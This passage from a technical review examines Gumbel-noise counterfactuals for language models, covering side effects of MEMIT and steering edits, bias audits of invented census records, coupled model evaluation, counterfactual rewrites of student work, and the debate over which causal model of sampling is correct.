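| MEMIT, koalas | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.976 |
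| Gender steering | GPT2-XL | about 30% | 0.863 |
| Gender steering | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.867 |
| Truthfulness steering | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.873 |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA3-8b | about 24% | 0.870 |

MEMIT had the smallest side effects. The researchers couldn't get its edits to work on LLaMA3-8b, so the fairest comparison is with gender steering on GPT2-XL, where MEMIT is also clearly ahead. The other scores are harder to judge because we don't know how similar two independent continuations of the same prompt would be. A score of 0.86 could mean that the text changed only slightly, or that it is no closer to the original than a fresh run would be.

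Some changes in this test are desirable. Instruction tuning is meant to affect how a model writes in general, and truthfulness steering might properly change a Wikipedia sentence because such sentences state facts. In one published pair, steering changed a moth's stated family from Crambidae to Noctuidae, which would be a success if Noctuidae is correct and a side effect if Crambidae is.

Gender steering was also at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted the map to biographies of male and female professors but applied it to every token, including those in sentences about moths and peace agreements. Altering only the states that looked male, as Singh and colleagues altered only some states in their toxicity experiments, might have done less damage to ordinary text.

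The published samples illustrate the side effects of the two MEMIT edits. Eight of the ten random pairs are identical, which is more than expected if a typical pair shares only the first 50% of its text, though the ten pairs come from only five prompts. In one of the other two pairs, the original text describes a species called *Naarda plenirena* as native to Mexico, Central America and parts of South America. After the koala edit, the text describes it as native to Switzerland and northern Italy and "now found only in" part of the country. The researchers made this edit with the sentence "Koalas are only found in New Zealand", so it may have affected how the model writes about the ranges of other species. One example can't establish this, but it is a reason to test edits on prompts about related facts as well as random prompts.

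### How much one changed word can do

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that even interventions designed to be minimal have considerable side effects, and add that small differences in word choice accumulate quickly as the model writes. The text might change because an edit disturbs the model's choices at many positions, or because it disturbs one choice and the model then continues from a different sentence.

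The shared beginning is less affected by accumulation than a count of all the changed words, because it ignores everything after the first difference. For the same reason, it can make a tiny change look large. In one pair, instruction tuning changed "nodding goosefoot" to "leafy goosefoot" and left the rest of the sentence the same, but the shared beginning still ends just before "nodding".

It also depends on the length of the text. Suppose an edit has a 5.4% chance of changing each word, as long as all the words before it are unchanged. The first change will then typically come after 12 or 13 words, which is half of a 25-word continuation but only an eighth of a 100-word one.

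An edit that shifts the next-word probabilities by only about 3% could produce MEMIT's 5.4% chance of changing each word. With Gumbel noise, moving 3% of the probability from some words to others changes the chosen word in between 3% and 6% of cases.

The definition leaves unclear whether the reported percentages include the five-word prompt that starts both texts and makes up at least a sixth of the whole sentence. If they exclude it, 50% and 24% correspond to chances of about 5% and 11% per word, so instruction tuning is about twice as disruptive as MEMIT. If they include it, the chances are about 7% and 27%, and instruction tuning is four times as disruptive.

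Edit distance, another common measure, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length. The goosefoot sentence would score as nearly unchanged. But edit distance also counts the later differences that an early change causes, so one different choice at the third word can make the whole text look changed.

To tell whether an edit has a broad side effect or whether later changes build up from earlier ones, one could give both models the original text up to each position and compare their next-word probabilities. Neither model would then see the consequences of an earlier change. With the recovered noise, one could also count the positions where the altered model would have chosen a different word given the original text. If a sentence changed almost completely, a count of 1 would mean that the edit directly changed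 one word and the other changes followed from it, while a count of 10 would mean that the edit had a broad effect.

A second comparison would measure accumulation by itself. It would put the first word that the edit changed into the original text, then let the unedited model continue with the original noise. Any further differences would come from that word, since the model and the noise are the same as in the original run.

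Chatzi and colleagues ran a general version of this experiment, changing the text rather than the model. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations. In each answer, they replaced one random token in the first half with another plausible token and had the model regenerate everything after it, once with the original noise and once with fresh noise. They then measured the edit distance between each new continuation and the original. They did the same separately with a token from the second half.

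Reusing the original noise kept the new texts closer to the old ones in both models, including when sampling from a shortened list of words. But the texts still changed, and here the replaced token was the only possible cause. In the story about the captain, renaming the ship or deleting the word "trusty" from its description also led to a different story, though both changes seem irrelevant. A large difference between an original text and its counterfactual is therefore weak evidence of a broad side effect unless researchers know how much replacing a single word would have changed the text.

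### Counterfactuals of biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested prompts that do concern the altered concept. They had LLaMA3 continue the opening words of 500 biographies from Bias in Bios, then generated counterfactual continuations under male-to-female steering. The original continuations used male pronouns. Of the counterfactuals, 52.2% used only female pronouns, 23.2% used only male pronouns, 16.6% used both, and 7.6% used none.

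Some of the counterfactuals are close to what a person would write if asked to change only the gender. One about a chemist in Chicago keeps the university, the degrees and the year of the first degree, though it says "She received his B.S." In other cases the person's work changes too. Kyle Thompson, an assistant professor in Kansas, teaches marketing, entrepreneurship and management in the original. In the counterfactual, "she" teaches early childhood education and child development at the same university. Jeffrey Stanton's field changes from statistical genetics to educational technology.

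A change of subject in these texts comes from the steered model itself, whereas in the decoded biographies from Avitan and colleagues' study it could have come from the inverter. But the altered hidden states may not have caused the change directly. The steering could have changed only "he" to "she", and the new pronoun could then have led the model to a subject it associates with women. Ravfogel and colleagues consider this possibility. They also note that they fitted the map to unpaired biographies, which reflect real differences between the careers of men and women.

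Replaying the noise in the unaltered model could help here. In Thompson's sentence, "he" comes before the subjects he teaches. If changing "he" to "she" without altering the hidden states still produced early childhood education, the pronoun would be enough to explain the change. If marketing stayed, the steering must have affected the choice of subject in some other way.

Readers can also mistake a change with another cause for a stereotype. In one GPT2-XL pair, a man who studies early childhood development at a school of education becomes a man who works in microbiology and immunology, which is not a shift towards stereotypically female work. None of the five published counterfactuals for GPT2-XL contains a female pronoun, and one changes "she" to "he".

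The researchers support their interpretation with a list of the words whose probability changed most. "Psychology" and "literature" rose while "biostatistics" fell, which is consistent with a gender stereotype. But "Illinois" and "Texas" also rose, and "Michigan" and "cognitive" fell. The researchers treat the fall of "complex" and "novel" as a sign of bias in how the model encodes gender, but two words in a list chosen after the fact are weak evidence for this. A count of how often people moved into and out of each academic field, compared with the same count for an unrelated steering vector, would be much better evidence.

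### Moving the Louvre

For the Louvre edit, the researchers generated 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL mentioned both the museum and Paris. In 54.6% of the counterfactuals the Louvre was in Rome, and in the rest it was still in Paris. Each counterfactual typically matched its original for only the first 23% of the sentence, compared with about 50% for the Wikipedia prompts, and details unrelated to the location also changed.

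An edit should affect sentences about the Louvre more than sentences about moths. Once "Paris" becomes "Rome", much of what follows may have to change for the sentence to make sense. Changes to unrelated details are better evidence of a side effect, but they could also result from earlier changes accumulating.

The 45.4% is not a simple failure rate for MEMIT either, because three of the 13 prompts already contain the word "Paris", for example "While in Paris, I attended a guided tour of the". Given such a prompt, a model that has learned that the Louvre is in Rome would have to name a different museum or contradict itself.

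Replaying the noise also makes the edited model more likely to keep the original city. Suppose the model makes a single choice between the two cities, and the edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.8 to 0.4. In fresh runs, the edited model writes "Paris" 40% of the time. Among texts where the original model wrote "Paris", however, the same-noise counterfactual keeps it in 0.4/0.8, or 50%, of cases. This 50% is the correct figure for what these particular sentences would have been, but fresh runs should be used to measure how often the edited model now puts the Louvre in Rome.

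### Bias in invented census records

Chatzi and colleagues used saved noise to look for bias in two unaltered models. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct to invent census records, 50 people at a time, with each person's attributes in a fixed order: age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education. After removing people with no income, they had 114 records from Llama and 158 from Ministral.

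They then changed a person's sex or race and had the model rewrite the rest of the record with the original noise. For sex they measured two effects on income:

- For the **total effect**, the model rewrites everything after the person's sex, so a woman might get a different occupation and, because of that, a different income.
- For the **direct effect**, all the other attributes before income stay as they were, including occupation, and the model rewrites only what comes after them.

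In Llama's records, most men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. This held for both effects, though the total effect varied more from person to person. Chatzi and colleagues describe the effects as moderate. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing medians would not have revealed these effects.

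In Ministral's records, race affected education. American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders would have had more education if they had belonged to any other group, and Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, some would have had occupations related to the humanities instead of science and technology.

Much of this doesn't depend on reusing the noise. The noise that made a person male is independent of the noise behind his occupation and income, so rewriting many men's records as women's with fresh noise would give the same average income. Reusing the noise makes the estimate more precise because less of the difference between the two records is due to chance, which matters with only 114 people. It is necessary only for claims about individuals, such as the claim that most men would have earned the same or less if they had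 been women. A different model of the noise could give the same men different counterfactual incomes and change that proportion.

The equal medians also need explaining, since changing a woman's sex and rewriting her record should produce a record like the men's. Perhaps the women differed from the men in age, which the model chooses before sex, or in the records that came before theirs in the list. The medians could also be equal by chance, since the sample is so small.

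The order of the attributes limits how the effects can be interpreted. Income comes before education in these records, so income can affect education but not the reverse. In society, education mostly influences income. The experiment shows how a model fills in a record from left to right, and a different order might produce different effects.

### Comparing two models under the same noise

Using the same noise can also make it easier to compare two models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis, Straitouri and colleagues, 2025), which McNichols and colleagues cite, uses "coupled" generation, in which the competing models share their random numbers.

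An invented example shows why this can save samples. Model A answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.5, and each answer is a single draw between the right word and the wrong one.

| | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 30% | 10% |
| Only B is right | 20% | 0% |
| Both right or both wrong | 50% | 90% |
| Average lead of A | 10 points | 10 points |
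| Variance of the lead on one question | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Shared and separate noise give the same average lead, but with shared noise the models disagree only when A's higher probability changes the outcome. Separate noise would require more than five times as many questions to estimate the lead equally precisely.

However, sharing the noise can change a ranking based on head-to-head wins. Of the comparisons that have a winner, A wins 60% with separate noise and 100% with shared noise. Both figures are correct, so people who rank models this way have to decide whether to count wins that are due to chance.

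The savings will be smaller for long answers, because once the texts diverge, the noise is less related to the words the models are choosing between. The models also need the same vocabulary, or a way to match their tokens, since each noise value belongs to a particular token.

### Rewriting students' work

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols and colleagues use replayed noise with the aim of producing a version of a student's text that would earn a different score on one criterion, such as organization, but otherwise stays similar. They want this because an example of a good essay may be so unlike the student's own work that the student can't see how to apply it.

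The researchers used 4,689 summaries of short reading passages by students in grades 3 to 12, and 2,279 essays by university students learning English. Experts had scored the summaries on five criteria and the essays on three. The researchers trained a language model on these texts, first to imitate student writing and then, using pairs of texts, to prefer the one with the requested score. They then replayed the noise inferred from a student's text, scaled by β, with a prompt that contained the text and asked for a new score.

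Each entry in the table gives similarity and then score agreement for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance, in characters, to the length of the longer text. Score agreement compares the requested score with the one a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini gave the new text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Method | Summaries | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for minimal edits | 0.314 / 0.183 | 0.305 / 0.188 |
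| Prompt with examples of each score | 0.308 / 0.327 | 0.330 / 0.264 |
| Prompt to find and replace the relevant passages | 0.498 / 0.103 | 0.308 / 0.325 |
| Replayed noise without training | 0.560 / 0.168 | 0.402 / 0.148 |
| Training without replayed noise | 0.324 / 0.688 | 0.224 / 0.608 |
| Training and replayed noise | 0.391 / 0.668 | 0.477 / 0.404 |

The full method beats all three prompts on score agreement, but this is due to the training, since the trained model does even better without the noise. The noise makes the texts more similar to the student's but lowers score agreement. On the summaries, similarity rises slightly and score agreement barely falls, while on the essays, similarity more than doubles and score agreement falls by a third. After only the first stage of training, replaying the noise gave a similarity of 0.795 on the summaries and a score agreement of about zero,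 so the model largely reproduced the student's text whatever score the prompt specified.

It is less certain how much of the gain in similarity comes from the student's noise itself. The researchers used β = 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. With so little noise, the model nearly always picks its most probable word, and that alone might bring the text closer to the one in the prompt. The published comparison of components doesn't include the right control, which would be fresh noise with the same β. Similarity did rise with β, and this is indirect evidence that the recovered noise matters. More fresh noise would be expected to make the text more random, and so less like the student's.

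In another test, the method relied heavily on having the student's text in the prompt. With β = 1 and no further training, similarity on the summaries was 0.612 with that text and 0.331 without it. Simply asking for minimal edits did almost as well as the latter, at 0.314. This is as one would expect, since the noise can't restore the original wording once words have shifted position, but a model can still return to it if the original is in the prompt.

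Four people with experience teaching English each compared the Gumbel method's rewrites of 50 summaries with quality-matched rewrites from the minimal-edit prompt. They judged the Gumbel version more similar to the student's text in 64 cases and the prompted version in 39, with 97 ties. They found the two about equally useful (88 to 78). When they judged the Gumbel version more similar, they usually also found it more useful (47 to 16). McNichols and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity makes feedback more useful, but a teacher who preferred one rewrite may have rated it higher on both questions.

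The method needs the logit of every word in the vocabulary, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. McNichols and colleagues could therefore test Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with prompts. On the summaries, Sonnet's best score agreement was 0.604, with a similarity of 0.359, and the much smaller trained Llama did better on both measures. On the essays, Sonnet reached a score agreement of 0.484, which was better than Llama's, but its similarity of 0.418 was worse.

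Students wrote these texts themselves, whereas language models generated the texts in the other experiments. Students plan, go back and revise, and no Gumbel noise determined their words. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as counterfactuals under a stand-in model of the writer. The rewrite shows what that model would have produced with noise that fits the student's words, but the student might have improved the summary differently.

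## Which causal model of sampling is right

A program can draw a word from a list of probabilities without any Gumbel noise, using a single random number. In the earlier three-word example, the original model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a flip changes these to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the original model wrote A. Suppose the program draws one number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and gives each word a stretch of that range as long as its probability. If it lays out the words in the order A, C, B, the stretches are:

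| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Altered model | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |

The original model wrote A, so the number was below 0.5. In the altered model, the interval from 0 to 0.5 assigns a length of 0.2 to A, 0.2 to C and 0.1 to B. Dividing these lengths by 0.5 gives counterfactual probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, whereas Gumbel noise gave 0.40, 0.51 and 0.09. With the order A, B, C, the probabilities would be 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

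As with the models Follow and Reverse, fresh runs can't show which answer is right. Anyone who wants a single answer needs another reason to prefer one mechanism.

### The case for Gumbel noise

Ravfogel and colleagues give two reasons for choosing Gumbel noise. The first relies on a model of human choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927):

1. Each word has a fixed score. Chance adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score, and the word with the highest total wins.
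2. The fixed scores are the logits, and the resulting probabilities are those of the softmax.
3. With more than two words, only Gumbel noise meets both conditions.
4. The noise is therefore Gumbel noise, which settles the counterfactual probabilities for every text and every change to the model.

The third step is a theorem by Yellott (1977), which assumes that the same rule gives the right probabilities when only some of the words are available, as the softmax does after rescaling. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, which doesn't reproduce the softmax. The theorem doesn't hold for two words, because only the difference between their noise values matters, and more than one kind of noise can produce the same distribution for that difference.

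The first premise is the weak one. In a person, the noise can stand for passing changes in how attractive each option seems. But a program can sample from the softmax exactly by drawing one random number, with no separate noise for each word. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone's model as mainly "an appeal to precedent". That precedent shows that the model is useful for studying human choices, but not that a computer samples this way.

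Their second reason is counterfactual stability, the rule that one word may switch to another only if the second word's probability rose relative to the first's. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which the single-number method breaks this rule. Four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the program reads the outcomes in numerical order, an original 2 always becomes a 3, although 3 has become less probable and 2 has not. Swapping 3 and 4 in the list turns every original 2 into a 4 instead.

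Ravfogel and colleagues object that such answers depend on an arbitrary ordering of the vocabulary. That is a good reason not to build a sampler this way if one wants informative counterfactuals. But if the program that generated the text used such an ordering, the ordering was one of the causes of the text.

### What stability leaves open

Stability doesn't determine which answer is right for the three-word flip. The single-number method satisfies stability here with either order, although it violates stability for other flips.

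Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, report that Gumbel noise is not the only mechanism that always obeys stability, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open. Haugh and Singal argue for calculating the range of answers over all admissible mechanisms. In their main example, a woman dies of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and a court wants to know the probability that she would have survived if she had had them. They treat the pairing of outcomes with and without the scans as unknown, and use an optimiser to find the pairings that fit the known probabilities and give the lowest and highest answers. A researcher who accepts stability can add it as a constraint.

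The stable range for the three-word flip can be worked out by hand. Under stability, only an original A can become A, and every original B stays B. C stays C in a share c of all noise settings, where c can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The altered model writes C in 0.2 of all settings, so A becomes C in 0.2 − c of all settings. The original word is A in 0.5 of all settings and stays A in 0.2, so A becomes B in the remaining 0.1 + c. Dividing 0.1 + c by 0.5 gives the stable range in the table. The last column covers all three original words.

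| Mechanism | A stays A | A becomes B | A becomes C | Any word stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 65% |
| One number, order A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| One number, order A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 70% |
| Separate draws | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 32% |
| All stable mechanisms | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.40 | 50% to 70% |
| All mechanisms | 0 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 1 | 0 to 0.40 | 0% to 70% |

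Whichever mechanism is right, this A would more likely than not have been a different word. Stability narrows the chance that it stays A to exactly 0.4, but does little to determine which word would have replaced it.

Haugh and Singal also question stability. In another of their examples, a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. For a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment, stability still allows "bad" as the counterfactual, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not of "bad". Gumbel noise gives "bad" a probability of about 6%. Sampling with a single random number, with the outcomes ordered bad, better, best, gives it a probability of zero, as the doctors' knowledge requires.

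So an ordering can be a strength when the outcomes have a natural order. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) proposes a condition called counterfactual ordering, which is stricter than stability and implies it. The words in a vocabulary rarely have an order that could justify such a condition.

Researchers continue to calculate bounds for medical and other decision processes, where the probabilities may be uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives lower and upper bounds on the answers that Gumbel noise gives across a set of possible probabilities. An open language model's probabilities are known exactly, so only the mechanism is in doubt. But bounds are much harder to calculate for a whole text than for one word, because each possible replacement changes the probabilities for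 the next word.

### Choosing a mechanism for a purpose

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) suggests choosing the mechanism that works best for a stated purpose. If the purpose is to keep as many outcomes unchanged as possible, Gumbel noise isn't the best choice. In the three-word flip, it keeps 65% of the words unchanged, while the best pairing keeps 70%. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that the best possible share is never more than twice the share under Gumbel noise.

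They also prove that no single mechanism can be best for every pair of distributions. Suppose one model writes A or B, a second writes A or C, and a third writes B or C, always with equal probability. For the first two to agree as often as possible, they must write A for the same half of the noise settings. For the other half, the first model writes B and the second writes C. To agree as often as possible with both, the third model would have to write B and C for the same settings, which is impossible. The conflict can be avoided when comparing only two of the models, but a causal mechanism has to cover every change anyone might ask about.

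Lorberbom and colleagues therefore train a mechanism for the kinds of change a researcher cares about. The mechanism first draws a hidden group at random. A neural network supplies a different version of the outcome probabilities for each group, and these versions must average to the true probabilities. The mechanism then uses Gumbel noise to pick an outcome from the drawn group's version. With only one group, this is ordinary Gumbel sampling.

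In one experiment, each outcome had a numerical score, and the aim was to estimate the difference in average score between two distributions with as little variance as possible. The table gives the variance for two kinds of score, each tested on its own set of distributions.

| Mechanism | Score rises with the outcome's number | Score goes up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise | 16.51 | 0.83 |
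| Gumbel noise | 14.02 | 0.50 |
| One number | 8.14 | 0.91 |
| Trained mechanism | 8.76 | 0.21 |
| Best possible pairing | 8.14 | 0.11 |

The single-number method was the best possible in the first test and worse than separate noise in the second. The trained mechanism did well in both.

All of these mechanisms give the same average difference, so a researcher who only wants the average can choose the most precise one. The choice matters more for claims about a particular case. Lorberbom and colleagues point out that minimising the variance amounts to assuming that the effect is spread as evenly as possible over the noise settings. A variance-minimising mechanism is therefore a poor way to find out whether an edit badly damages a few texts and leaves the rest alone, because choosing it means assuming that the damage is spread as evenly as possible.

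Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can confirm the choice and that critics may therefore call it unprincipled. They reply that the training objective can include principles such as stability, and that researchers are responsible for choosing suitable criteria. Including these criteria in the objective makes the assumptions explicit, but it gives no evidence that a particular text came from the trained mechanism.

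### Beckers's alternative: run the model again

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that counterfactuals about prompts don't need shared noise. It treats each word as a truly random draw whose probabilities depend on the word's causes. A word stays the same if all its causes stay the same, and is redrawn from the new probabilities if any of them changes.

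Every word in a language model's answer depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. A different prompt therefore changes the causes of every word, and nothing about the original answer carries over. If a model was asked for its favourite colour and said blue, we can find out what it would have said if asked for its favourite food by asking it that question. This method also works on closed models, because it needs no access to the logits or the sampler.

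*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) defends the general theory behind this. Pearl adds unobserved variables to a probabilistic model until they determine every outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and concludes that counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers accepts the objection but still considers counterfactuals meaningful. He includes only variables that stand for something real and treats the remaining probabilities as genuine chance. If the model then contains all the causes, the outcome under one condition gives no information about the outcome under another. In the earlier example of the hidden coin, this corresponds to separate tosses for "off" and "on".

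Dawid's objection is a good one when applied to Gumbel noise. If a program picked each word with a single random number, it never drew a separate noise value for each word in the vocabulary, so hindsight sampling recovers values that never existed. But the single number did exist and helped cause the word, and this would be true even if the number came from a physical source of randomness. By Beckers's own standard, a causal model that leaves it out is incomplete.

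Beckers considers the single number under what he calls the literal interpretation. Most computers produce "random" numbers with a deterministic formula, starting from a seed such as the time. Taken literally, the program involves no chance, and the seed determines what it would have answered to another prompt. He objects that this answer could then change completely because of irrelevant details, such as whether the model ran on Tuesday or Wednesday. He prefers to define a language model by its probabilities and ignore how a computer draws from them, which is also the standard way to interpret programs that use randomness.

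The Tuesday example is a weaker objection than it seems, because a question about a different prompt would normally hold the day fixed. The literal answer is well defined, though it may reveal more about the random number generator than about the model. The disagreement is therefore largely about what "the model" means. A fresh run answers the question if "the model" means the probabilities, but if it means the program that produced this text, the answer also has to account for the random numbers that program used.

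On Beckers's view, the Gumbel method falls between these interpretations because it includes a sampling process in the causal model but may replace the real process with another that satisfies stability. This criticism fits hindsight sampling better than Chatzi and colleagues' experiments, in which Gumbel noise did produce the texts. Beckers also says that stability is the method's only motivation, but this overlooks the argument from Thurstone.

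### Stability as a preference for closeness

Beckers regards Gumbel sampling as a fresh run with an added preference for outputs close to the original. He illustrates the difference with 1,000 equally likely answers and a new prompt that leaves them equally likely. Under stability, the model would certainly have given the same answer, whereas a fresh run would give it one time in 1,000.

Beckers proposes adding stability without noise. His method takes the probabilities under the new prompt, removes the outputs that stability rules out, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In an example from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), two possible outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under this method, and 0.35 and 0.65 with Gumbel noise. Beckers concludes that Gumbel noise adds a bias that stability doesn't require.

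His rule has a drawback he doesn't mention, which the three-word flip shows. Under the rule, an original A becomes A, B or C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, an original B stays B, and an original C becomes B three times out of four. Weighted by how often the original model produces each word, the overall probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15. The altered model actually produces them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so averaging the rule's counterfactuals over many texts would give the wrong effect for the flip. Gumbel noise and all other shared-noise mechanisms give the right average.

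Beckers leaves changes to a model's parameters for later work, so his theorem doesn't cover edits or flips. It would be natural to treat the parameters as causes of every word, and then the counterfactual for an edited model would also be a fresh run. If someone flipped a hidden state partway through a text, the earlier words would stay the same and the model would resample all the later ones.

Neither Ravfogel and colleagues nor Chatzi and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Other researchers, including McNichols and colleagues, have continued to use Gumbel noise, mostly for practical reasons. *TACC* (2026) uses it in causal models with discrete outcomes because it provides an explicit noise variable that one can infer exactly.

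### Auditing an edit

Fresh runs are badly suited to finding out which texts an edit changed. In the three-word example, a fresh run of the unedited model differs from the original word 62% of the time, and a fresh run of the edited model differs 68% of the time, so most of the differences have nothing to do with the edit.

Shared noise removes those differences. For this flip, Gumbel noise changes 35% of the words, and other stable mechanisms change 30% to 50%. The side effects that Ravfogel and colleagues report therefore depend partly on the choice of Gumbel noise, and could be larger or smaller with another stable mechanism.

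The lower limit of 30% doesn't depend on that choice. It is the total probability that moved from some words to others, and no mechanism can change the word less often than that. An auditor could calculate it at every position of the original text and report it alongside the Gumbel counterfactuals.

If the program's real random numbers are available, the auditor could replay them instead. With the order A, C, B, every original C would then become B, even though C's probability didn't change. This would be the true answer for those runs but a poor guide to what the flip did to C. Gumbel noise is more useful for that, as long as the auditor presents it as a convention for measuring change and not as a reconstruction of what the program did.

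### Explaining an output

Beckers's strongest argument against closeness is that it makes counterfactual explanations harder to find. Such an explanation identifies a small change to the prompt that would have led to a substantially different output, but a method based on closeness favours similar outputs.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.3 and "No" otherwise, and on one run it answers "Yes". A small change to the prompt then lowers the probability of "Yes" to 0.2. A fresh run with the new prompt gives "No" 80% of the time, but if stability holds, the original answer would have switched to "No" only 33% of the time.

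But running the original prompt again would also give "No" 70% of the time. A researcher who relied on the 80% would credit the new prompt with a difference that is mostly due to chance. The 33% is closer to what a researcher needs to explain the original answer, if one accepts stability. For a researcher who only wants a prompt that reliably produces "No", fresh runs are enough, and the original random draw doesn't matter.

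Beckers suggests a different filter for explanations, which keeps only outputs that differ enough from the original and are at least as probable under the new prompt as the original was under the old one. He hasn't tested it yet. Because the filter discards outputs similar to the original, it could supply examples of different answers but couldn't show how often the answer would have changed.

He also proposes using fresh runs to check models' explanations of themselves. A researcher could ask a model how it would have answered another prompt, then give it that prompt and compare its answer with its prediction. This is a sensible test of whether the model can predict its own behaviour, and it requires no assumption about noise.

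### Comparing two models

When researchers compare average accuracy, the choice of mechanism affects only how many samples they need. Beckers accepts Gumbel noise for this purpose. Lorberbom and colleagues' trained mechanisms would also work, since they don't have to describe how the models really sample.

Head-to-head win rates, however, depend on how the random draws are paired. In the earlier example, the model with 60% accuracy won 60% of the decided comparisons against the model with 50% accuracy when the noise was separate, and 100% when it was shared. If the first model were right whenever a shared random number between 0 and 1 was below 0.6, and the second whenever it was above 0.5, the better model would win only 56%. Anyone who ranks models by wins should therefore state how they paired the draws.
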